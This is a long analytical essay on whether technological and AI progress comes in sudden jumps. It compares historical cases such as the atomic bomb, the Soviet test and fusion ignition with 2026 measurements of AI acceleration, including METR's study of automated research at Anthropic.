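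Of Grace's replies, the one to the research feedback loop argument has held up worst. Grace argued that feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate events, but said that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth would strengthen the argument. Economists have since built such models, and some of their central estimates imply acceleration once AI has fully automated the research.

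Many of these replies rely on the claim that other technologies share the feature in question and have seldom jumped, so they are only as strong as the evidence that jumps are rare. The review calls the historical rate extremely low and cites around five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress, but the finished dataset contains 15 robust ones.

The last argument is that AlphaZero's ability to play several games was itself a jump. Grace had not investigated whether it was. A single case would not prove much, but AI Impacts would consider further jumps more likely if recent AI progress had included at least one substantial jump in something people were already trying to improve.

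## Who was surprised by the atomic bomb and other large programmes

The atomic bomb is the second-largest jump in AI Impacts' table, and people often compare AI with it. The Manhattan Project, which built it, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Its leaders knew for years what they were trying to build and, by the end, what day they would test it. German physicists who had worked on the same problem at first refused to believe the news of the bomb.

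### What jumped in 1945

Engineers rate an explosive by the mass of TNT that would release as much energy as one kilogram of it. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* traces this rating from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive per kilogram before the atomic bomb. Chemical explosives differ little on this measure, but Fat Man, the type of plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, was about 2,400 times as powerful per kilogram as hexanitrobenzene, or just over 11 doublings. Each doubling took roughly 620 years on the earlier trend, so the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress. Using a straight-line trend, or one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

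AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, rather than to the chain reaction. Fermi's reactor had already sustained a chain reaction in 1942, at a power of only half a watt. A threshold can explain when a process takes off but not how far it will go, so someone who expects AI to cross one needs a separate argument for how much its capabilities would then increase.

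Energy per dollar gives a very different picture:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, at 1920 prices | $5,600 |
| TNT, at 1920 prices | $10,500 |
| Early plutonium bomb, production cost only | $16,800 |
| Average for the first nine bombs, including development | $111,000 |

By these figures, the bomb was not especially cost-effective, but the evidence is weak. The production cost comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his bomb had cost, and the pilot guessed $25 million. The prices for chemical bombs cover only the explosive, not the other parts. AI Impacts also found too few earlier prices to measure any jump in cost-effectiveness.

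Energy per dollar is also an imperfect measure of what a wartime government pays for. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that one aircraft could deliver a nuclear bomb, while the same energy in small bombs needed many aircraft and crews, which cost far more than the explosives. The advantage is smaller than the energy suggests, because the area a blast destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its energy. By that rule, a 20,000-ton explosion flattens about as much ground as 740 one-ton bombs, which would still take 74 aircraft carrying ten tons each. Grace generally expects progress to be smoother on measures closer to what people want, but suspects that the bomb may be an exception.

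Grace also uses the bomb to test an explanation for smooth progress that resembles Christiano's. The explanation is that if projects get a little cheaper every year, someone should carry out each one as soon as it is barely worth the money, so nothing should suddenly become a bargain. But a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible, so nobody was putting it off until it got cheaper. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that the bomb was already worth building when people discovered it. Christiano's argument applies to things that investors already know they want, whereas governments did not know to want the bomb before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938.

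### The factories that came first

The Manhattan Project had spent $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). About 80 percent went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, mainly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for only 4 percent, although histories of the bomb usually concentrate on it. Nearly three quarters of all spending went to construction and other start-up costs rather than to operating the plants.

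In late 1942 the bomb existed mostly on paper. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows from a once-secret personnel report that the workforce peaked 22 months later at 125,310. Because turnover was high, about half a million people took part during the war, or one American in 250. Only a couple of thousand were at Los Alamos at any one time.

Monthly spending rose from $2 million in January 1943 to $111 million in August 1944, according to figures from the project's official history that a reader posted beneath that article. By the end of 1944 the project had spent about three quarters of what it would spend by the end of July 1945, but it had not yet produced a nuclear explosion. Anyone who could track the spending would have seen it rise steeply but continuously for two years, while someone tracking only the power of explosives would have seen no change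 until the test.

The factories were visible, but most of the people who built them did not know their purpose, and the government kept it out of the newspapers. An outsider who noticed the construction also needed to know enough physics to guess why anyone would want the factories.

### What the project's own scientists expected

The project tested its plutonium design in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, under the code name Trinity. The scientists were confident of the date, weather permitting, but unsure of the result. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, they planned their measurements for an explosion equal to 100 to 10,000 tons of TNT. Six days before the test, they put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the official yield declared in 1945 was 18,600 tons, more than four and a half times that estimate.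 Later analyses raised the figure to 21,000 tons and then to about 24,800.

Scientists at Los Alamos also bet on the yield, and most of them guessed low. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, reportedly chose 200 tons, though other accounts say 300. He also bet $10 that the bomb would not work. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the conventional explosives that would compress the plutonium, chose 1,000 tons. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* recounts that Kistiakowsky trusted his team's explosives but doubted the physicists' calculations, while the physicists trusted their calculations but doubted the explosives. The physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18,000 tons, which he picked only because the low numbers were taken.

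These errors were small compared with the jump itself. If Fat Man had released a fifth as much energy, it would still have been about 5,500 years ahead of the old trend instead of 7,000. The scientists foresaw most of the jump but underestimated the yield by a factor of five or six. They also allowed for their uncertainty by making safety arrangements for yields of up to 20,000 tons, five times their best estimate, though later analyses put the actual yield above that.

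A week after the successful test, Oppenheimer still saw a 12 percent chance that the first plutonium bomb used in combat would perform below its best, and a 6 percent chance that it would yield less than 5,000 tons. The scientists trusted the simpler uranium design enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test first.

### The German physicists at Farm Hall

Ten German nuclear physicists heard about Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the Allies were holding them and secretly recording their conversations. Otto Hahn, who co-discovered fission, said he hadn't thought a bomb would be possible for another twenty years. Werner Heisenberg, who had directed the German research, said he didn't believe a word of it, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. Their disbelief lasted until the official announcement at nine that evening,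 according to the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* from German History in Documents and Images.

They knew that a bomb was possible in principle. In June 1942 they had told Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build one with the resources they had. The Americans did it in about three, with vastly greater resources. Much of the talk that evening was about those resources. Paul Harteck said they had known how to investigate one method of separating uranium, but it would have meant employing a hundred people, which was impossible. Heisenberg said they would not have had the courage in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. Wellerstein likewise thinks that Germany's failure to reach industrial production mattered much more than any mistake Heisenberg made about chain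 reactions.

The German scientists had some clues. American colleagues sent Hahn papers until 1940, and he had gathered from them that the Americans were interested in the subject. Von Weizsäcker had heard from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric. Neither clue showed the scale of the effort, and experts who judged what was feasible by their own budgets would have struggled to imagine a rival with a hundred times as many workers.

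Heisenberg remarked that an invention, unlike a discovery, really surprises only people who have had nothing to do with it, and he found it odd to be surprised after five years of work on uranium. But his account of what he had expected is unreliable. On the evening of 6 August 1945, he recalled that about a year earlier he had told a Foreign Office contact, with complete conviction, that the Americans could not have a uranium bomb to drop on Dresden. The next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible. He may have given both answers, but claims about who foresaw an event are weak evidence without a record from before it.

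The same evening, von Weizsäcker and his colleague Karl Wirtz agreed that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build a bomb, but it took four.

### American intelligence and the Soviet bomb

The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, was a surprise without a jump. The bomb was about as powerful as the American ones of 1945, so it added nothing to the world record. But it arrived years before American intelligence expected it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been estimating the date since 1946, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows that its analysts became more precise and less accurate as they went on:

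| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | none given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

In July 1948, 14 months before the Soviet test, the analysts' most probable date for it was mid-1953, five years away. A memorandum to President Truman that month, preserved by Atomic Archive as *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, described even mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". The analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, according to Burr (2009), a collection of declassified documents on the test.

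The analysts' main mistake was to trust pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. In fact it was mining usable deposits in the Urals. Strong evidence against the surveys came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month when the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. In June 1947 the analysts recognised that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but concluded that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore to supply them.

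They also used the American project as a timetable. They assumed that the Soviet Union had reached America's position of December 1942 and would advance at the same pace, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one four months before that. Its scientists had information from spies and American publications, help from German specialists, and the certainty that a bomb could work. Those who follow a pioneer can often move faster, so the pioneer's schedule is a poor lower limit on how long they will take.

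People disagreed about whether the first Soviet atomic test had been a surprise. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that his agency had been out by only "a few months", measuring from the earliest date in the estimates. The committee's chairman replied by reading out the most probable date, which was nearly four years after the test.

America's preparations for a surprise worked better than its forecasts. In 1947 the government ordered the air force to develop a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests, although analysts did not expect one soon, and the system was operating routinely by spring 1949. On 3 September an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, which set off the system's 112th alert. The previous 111 all had natural causes. Truman announced the Soviet test 20 days later, which probably astonished Stalin,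 who had not known that the Americans could detect it.

### Castle Bravo

American scientists with a decade of experience underestimated the yield of a bomb they had designed themselves. They expected the Castle Bravo test, held at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, to yield about 6 megatons (the equivalent of 6 million tons of TNT), but it yielded 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium when struck by neutrons. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. They assumed lithium-7, about 60 percent of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But very fast neutrons split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and release another neutron, so the bomb made far more tritium than planned. The extra fusion produced more fast neutrons, which split more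 of the uranium around the fuel.

Bravo exceeded the previous record yield, 10.4 megatons from an American device in 1952, by less than half. Its designers had underestimated the yield by a factor of two and a half. This was a smaller error than at Trinity, but it did much more harm, because fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. Bravo's designers had trusted a calculation that omitted one reaction, whereas the Trinity scientists had known they were guessing and left a wide margin.

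### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility in California, by contrast, had a public goal and deadline. Its 192 laser beams heat a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of heavy hydrogen until its atoms fuse. Ignition occurs when fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses energy, so that the reaction sustains itself. The facility began experiments in 2009, and its leaders aimed for ignition by 2012 but missed that target by a wide margin.

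By 2018 the best experiment had released about 54 kilojoules of fusion energy, and by early 2021 about 170. On 8 August 2021 a single shot released about 1,350 kilojoules from 1,900 kilojoules of laser energy. Output had tripled in the previous three years. At that pace, an eightfold rise would have taken more than five years, but it took about six months, which put the shot roughly five years ahead of the trend. The trend is not robust because it rests on so few data points, and the jump falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

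The scientists' next attempts to repeat the result reached at most about half the August yield, because tiny flaws in a capsule matter a great deal near the threshold. On 5 December 2022, they used a thicker capsule and 8 percent more laser energy, and got 3,150 kilojoules of fusion energy from 2,050 kilojoules of laser energy. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target.

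Specialists knew the physics of fusion ignition and roughly what would happen beyond the threshold, and their progress was public, but they could not say when they would cross it. Their first forecast was about a decade too early, whereas the CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic test was four years too late. A planner who treated 2012 as a firm date for ignition would have been ready far too soon, and one who concluded from the missed date that ignition was out of reach would have been unprepared for the jump.

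### When a crash programme can work

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) imagine the United States spending 40 percent of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932. The country would probably still have had no atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could divide the work into separate tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, and thousands of people could work on them at once.

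Levin and Maas call this stage a runway. The main theoretical breakthroughs are complete, and a huge injection of resources could finish the job within several years instead of a decade or more. A runway appears when a problem has enough "surface area", their term for how far people can divide it up and work on the parts at the same time. Governments may then change their behaviour abruptly, even if the technology has advanced only a little, because they could now win a race that they could not have won before.

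They consider three possibilities for AGI: the runway lies ahead, the field is already on it, or there will be no runway because a single final discovery will make existing computers suddenly capable of AGI. In 2020 they thought the first most likely, based on what informed people were doing. Almost no leading laboratory said it had a full plan for AGI, none had secured even several billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret state project.

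The funding signal has since reversed. Levin and Maas put the scale of a Manhattan Project at about $80 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of American national income, and thought private companies could not afford it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expected about $760 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. Not all of that is for AI, and investors can be wrong. Levin and Maas cite an American military programme that spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence from 1983 to 1993, long before the field was ready. Still, by their test, the case that AI has reached the runway is much stronger than it was in 2020.

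If it has, a state would find it harder to cause a sudden jump just by spending money. In 2020 a government could have outspent every AI laboratory many times over. To spend ten times as much as those four companies do now, the United States would need about a quarter of its national income.

In the Korea Times column, the management scholar Gautam Mukunda uses Wellerstein's figures to argue that intelligence alone won't give AI unlimited power. Los Alamos had some of the best physicists in the world and still needed the factories. This is a good argument against expecting instant progress in medicine or manufacturing. It is less reassuring about AI itself, because companies are already building the equivalent of the factories. The Los Alamos scientists had to wait for plutonium, and they tested the bomb less than three weeks after receiving enough of it. In AI, the computers may be finished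 before anyone has the idea needed for a sudden jump, in which case their construction would give no warning of when the jump will happen.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission reporting to the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI. A few months later, the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons accepts that the comparison highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. But a bomb does its harm when someone uses it as a weapon, while the harm from a publicly released AI model can emerge later from what users do with it. That harm may come well after the release and surprise the developer as much as anyone.

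Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison more completely. They argue that the bomb made sense as a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to lack both properties, because researchers disagree about its definition, no level of ability has special significance, and businesses will take decades to reorganise around it. People could therefore identify AGI only in retrospect, and a company's announcement of it would give governments and businesses no reason to act differently.

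Even recognising a nuclear explosion depended on who was observing and what instruments they had. The German physicists held at Farm Hall at first thought the news of Hiroshima was a bluff, and the United States needed special filters and several weeks of analysis to confirm the Soviet test. AI has no equivalent of radioactive dust and no clear milestone, which makes surprises harder to rule out because nobody knows which measurement would give warning.

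Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that any country could keep a lasting lead, because hundreds of thousands of AI specialists work in private companies and cannot all keep secrets. The Manhattan Project is mixed evidence. It employed half a million people and still surprised the German physicists, mainly because few of its workers knew what they were making. AI researchers do know, so their employers can't rely on the same ignorance. By the time the Germans were surprised, the Soviet Union had known about the project for years from spies among the few who understood the work.

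## Whether AI progress has already jumped

Researchers have several measurements of AI progress but have not agreed on which would give warning of a jump. Most were rising faster in 2026 than in 2023. That alone doesn't show a jump, because growth can speed up without a sharp break. The answer also depends on whether a measurement includes companies' unreleased internal models.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

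The first big dispute about jumps in language models concerned "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On three-digit addition, for example, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply.

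Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the step. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a model has to write a 20-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole number right with probability p^20. If each new model halves the error rate per digit, the results are:

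| Model | Errors per digit | Whole numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2nd | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3rd | 10% | 12% |
| 4th | 5% | 36% |
| 5th | 2.5% | 60% |
| 6th | 1.25% | 78% |

The error rate falls at a constant pace, but the score for getting entire numbers right stays near zero for two models and then rises sharply. On a test with only 50 questions, the first two models might well both score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules like this one accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

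Their explanation doesn't make the steps harmless. A 20-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. But the explanation does make the step easier to forecast. Someone who tracks the errors per digit can work out when whole numbers will start to come out right, much as Fermi's team could forecast the reactor's threshold. This requires knowing which underlying quantity to track.

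Giving partial credit doesn't remove every sudden jump, either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, even with a smoother score, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a threshold. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar position. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents a single measure of prediction error that has fallen with each major advance, but concedes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, so new abilities still come as a surprise however they are scored.

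### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures. Two are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, which is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two are an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

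Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than finding the curve that best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

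Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best forecasts came from separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. On this reading, AI capabilities jumped in 2024 and began improving faster at the same time.

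The evidence for a jump is not robust, however. On any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the two lines. The new models also came with other changes, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing per answer, so Epoch AI could not isolate the cause. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated training.

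Reasoning models are still a fair example of what DeepMind's safety plan allows for: a new training technique, within the current approach, that performs above the previous trend from the start. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed them.

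METR's time horizons illustrate both the acceleration and the difficulty of measuring it. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the scores of several leading models, from which the doubling times follow:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
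| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

The last score is very uncertain. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks hard enough to find its upper limit, and the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months, which is slower than before reasoning models; if it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be six weeks. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact, though the same data could not rule out a jump.

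### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a jump in a single model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release. The AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and includes internal benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on it in February, and Mythos scored about 161 two months later, when the trend was 15.7 points a year.

That trend predicted a gain of 2.6 points in two months, and Mythos gained about 8. The extra 5.4 points put the model roughly four months ahead. Anthropic's system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, put Mythos 5.8 points above a slightly flatter trend, which is a lead of five months. AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump is ten years of progress, which at 15.7 points a year would be 157 points, nearly as much as Mythos's entire score. Still, a lead of four or five months would use up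 most of the slack in a plan that had allowed six months.

A new, faster trend is much harder to estimate from so few models. Anthropic's growth rate rose by a factor of 1.86 if the change of pace began with Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos, and results from two later models don't support it. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was only about a point above the old trend, though it was a smaller model and had little time to benefit from Mythos's help. Model 2, a later internal model, scored just 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress at the old rate, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates Model 2, which did much better on a test of replacing Anthropic's own researchers.

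A bigger training run could explain a one-off gain like this. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. A company can't make its models five times larger every few months.

On the broader ECI, which compares models from all the leading companies, Mythos was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on that index, and Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, attributes much of the company's acceleration to catching up, which can happen without the industry as a whole speeding up. Anthropic's sales are similarly hard to treat as evidence about the industry. Its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, but Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, asks how much of such growth could continue once Anthropic had no more customers to take from OpenAI.

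Mythos was therefore a small jump for Anthropic and no clear jump for AI as a whole, but it was a much larger surprise in computer security. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says it found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos was a few months ahead of schedule on a general index, yet it changed what defenders of computer networks had to do that spring.

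### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a far more detailed record from inside the company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They used benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

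METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on the scores and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

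After a year at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would be 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, with a confidence interval of six months to almost two years. The 0.9-year lead would be more than twice the lead Mythos had in April, but it would have built up over a year, so it would be a faster trend rather than a jump.

The same year of progress could easily have looked like a jump to customers and a steady acceleration to staff. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. METR also had the scores of three internal models, whose training runs finished between July and October, and these fit that explanation badly. Including them is also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model,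 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to AI, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. That share of the extra 0.9 gives a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. METR is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough would not account for the speedup lasting so long. The timing also fits AI as the main cause, since the speedup began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Most of the speedup still came from AI assisting people.

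Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

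A twelvefold gain for individuals is at least compatible with a twofold gain for the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers' labour had to become roughly ten times as productive to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which had not sped up, so software had to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour had to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas also get harder to find. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

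METR says its estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because AECI scores have sometimes understated the change in real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in this conclusion.

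The largest problem is that outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The finding deserves considerable weight because METR's staff saw the evidence and have no obvious reason to exaggerate, but the published part of the report alone would not justify the same confidence. Several forecasters shortened their timelines because of the finding.

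METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

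### Other explanations for the speedup

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the AECI scores as a jump followed by a smaller change of pace. In Rodriguez's summary of his view, Mythos came from a much bigger training run and gained a one-off boost. Once Ord allows for that boost, progress since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not rely mainly on these scores, which were just the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. Both points are reasonable. Ord has shown that the public data fit more than one explanation, and only people who have read the redacted pages can say whether the rest of the evidence rules out his.

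Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests the company may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but became convinced that the speedup was real.

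Tadepalli was less convinced about its cause. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but a company also needs computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI triples the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers and the company triples its research compute to match, progress triples. The extra labour alone would raise progress only 1.83-fold, so it explains about 42 percent of the gain. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to expand its research compute in this way, and puts AI's share of the actual acceleration below 50 percent, while METR puts it at 80 percent. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, two economists whom Naam cites, also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs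 appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers so productive, an economist could credit the gain to the computers or to the AI. The cause matters more for forecasts, because a speedup that needs more and more computers will slow when the company can't get them, whereas one that comes from AI labour alone could continue on the same chips.

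### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a record that depends less on the choice of benchmarks. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

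With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37 percent. OpenAI measures this mainly on its own code. Its account of what appeared at each level shows how much can change with small gains in prediction:

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
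| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | major results on open mathematics problems |

Pretraining loss fell slowly for years. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It then fell steeply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and fell further with the next internal model. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown, since each further reduction normally takes more resources than the last.

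Nine months at seven times the old rate would equal 63 months of earlier progress, which puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. No other general measure of AI shows so large a departure. But the lead is less than ten years, and the multiple is high partly because the earlier rate was so low. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, OpenAI admits that its set of unseen data is small, and some critics ask whether the company has corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

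Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep improvement mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The curve is therefore weaker evidence of a research feedback loop than METR's study, although AI meaningfully helped design OpenAI's latest models.

The acceleration that Epoch AI found also does not show up in the loss record. Pretraining loss was nearly flat when reasoning models appeared, and it did not capture their gains because those came from later stages of training. A planner who watched only the loss would have seen stagnation in 2024 and 2025 and then an apparent break in 2026, while the ECI rose throughout. Neither record is enough on its own to test for a jump.

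### Sudden results in benchmarks and mathematics

Single benchmarks have produced much more dramatic changes. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of research-level mathematics, went from about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

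A steady rise in ability can produce results like these. The formula that Epoch AI uses to build its mathematics index gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here a is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. On a test where a is 1 and every question is equally hard, a model whose ability is three points below the difficulty scores 5 percent. If its ability rises by a steady half a point a month, it scores 50 percent after six months and 95 percent after a year. Real tests mix easier and harder questions, which spreads the rise over a longer period, but test designers often choose questions just beyond the current models, which puts the steep part of the curve immediately ahead.

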